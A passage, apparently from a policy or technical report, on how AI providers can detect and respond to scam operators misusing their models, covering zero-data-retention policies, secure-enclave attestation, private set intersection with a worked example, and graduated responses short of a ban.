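OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system better suited to cases where the customer is dishonest. Its Private Safety Processing also looks for patterns across interactions, but it sends OpenAI the category and severity of a suspected problem, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act. The customer still receives the full alert and can choose to share the content to appeal.

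OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer on particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then review content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a fraudster time to move elsewhere. It is unclear whether relationship fraud would count as severe risk activity.

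Secure hardware could make promises about staff access easier to verify. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that a trusted execution environment keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The protection holds even if an attacker controls the operating system. A fraud detector could use it like this:

1. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the detector's code.
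2. The processor measures the code it has loaded and signs the result. This step is called attestation.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and the fingerprint, then releases the key to the conversations.
4. The detector reads the text inside the protected environment and sends out only a category and a severity.

Much of the technology exists. Meta has built a system of this kind for WhatsApp features such as summarising unread messages, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described how to run AI models on such hardware. In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that these methods can support strong safeguards without routine human access. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals and software updates.

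Scammers change their methods, so the provider would have to update its detector often, and somebody would have to inspect each new version. If the provider published the code, scammers could study it. If it kept the code secret, customers could use the fingerprint to confirm that the approved program was running, but not to learn what it looked for. An independent auditor could inspect the code in confidence, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

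Appeals are difficult because nobody at the provider can see the conversations the software scanned. An honest companion-app developer could share conversations to show that her app is legitimate, but they contain her users' secrets and details of her product. Sharing the system prompt and sign-up screen first would avoid some of that exposure. Secure hardware also doesn't help people who object to any software scanning their messages.

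### Matching lists without exchanging them

A dating app may hold the phone numbers of banned scammers, some of whom are also an AI provider's customers. Hashing alone wouldn't hide the numbers on each company's list, so a method called private set intersection also has each company use a secret that it doesn't share.

Both companies first turn each phone number into a value *h* by the same public rule. The dating app raises its values to a secret power *a* and sends them to the provider, which raises them to its own secret power *b*. For the provider's list, the provider applies *b* first and the app then applies *a*. Both calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime number. Since (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ, a phone number on both lists ends up as the same value, and the companies can compare the results.

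As a small example, let the prime be 23, *a* be 3 and *b* be 5. A phone number with *h* = 2 becomes 8 and then 16 if *a* is applied first, and 9 and then 16 if *b* is applied first. One with *h* = 3 ends up as 12, so it doesn't match. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent method, so that neither company can work out the other's secret. Each company can learn how long the other's list is, but not which phone numbers on it don't match.

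A dishonest participant could still add guessed numbers to its list to find out who is a customer, so the companies would need to limit or audit the lists. Phone companies also reassign numbers, so a match may point to an innocent new owner. No AI provider appears to have described using this method against scams.

Matching could help most with accounts that pass the integrity checks, because a fraudster whose payment card raises no suspicion may have used the account's phone number on a dating app. If matching recovered 4 of the 13 frauds that those checks cleared, the maximum recall would rise from 25% to 45%.

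### Responses short of a ban

The more a response would harm an honest operator, the more evidence it needs. Suppose that banning an honest operator does as much harm as leaving a fraud alone until the next review. If *p* is the chance that the account is fraudulent, a ban is worthwhile when *p* is above 50%. Suppose also that a limit on growth prevents 30% of the fraud's harm and does an honest operator 2% as much harm as a ban. The limit is worthwhile when 0.30 × *p* is greater than 0.02 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 6%.

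On these assumptions, the provider should neither ban nor limit the growth of the 567 accounts, where *p* is 3%. It should limit the growth of the 39, where *p* is 41%. The last 17, where *p* is 88%, pass the threshold for a ban, but a person should review them first because two are honest.

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed harms. If the fraud does ten units of harm, a ban becomes worthwhile at about a 9% chance of fraud, which would justify banning all 39 accounts, including 23 honest ones. This assumes that the only alternative to an immediate ban is doing nothing until the next review. If someone can review the 39 accounts within a day, the provider can limit their growth in the meantime and avoid most of the mistaken bans.

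| Response | Effect on a fraud group | Cost to an honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on growth | Protects people it hasn't yet contacted | Turns away new users for a while |
| Cut in existing traffic | Slows current scams until the group finds another model | Interrupts existing users |
| Identity check | Stops some false identities, but a registered company can pass | Documents and delay |
| Questions about the product | Produces claims that the provider can check, but warns the group | A short reply |

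Rate limits work badly if the group can open more accounts, so the provider should apply one limit across all the accounts it has linked together. A limit on a single account would barely have affected the dating studio, which used many throwaway organisations.

Anthropic can already require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Such a targeted check suits the 39 accounts better than a check on every new customer, since those accounts have already failed the integrity checks. But a trafficked worker's passport may be genuine, so passing doesn't prove that the person named on it controls the account.

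If only some users of a translation product are scammers and the operator labels its end users, the provider can restrict the scammers instead of the whole product. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises operators to make people log in, and says requiring a credit card or ID reduces the risk further. A provider could ask a suspicious operator which of these steps it takes, and make continued access depend on the answer.

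For an app with romantic personas, the most useful question to ask the developer is how users learn that they are talking to an AI. An honest developer can send a screenshot of the sign-up screen within minutes. The dating studio could have sent a fake one, so the provider should install the app and check.
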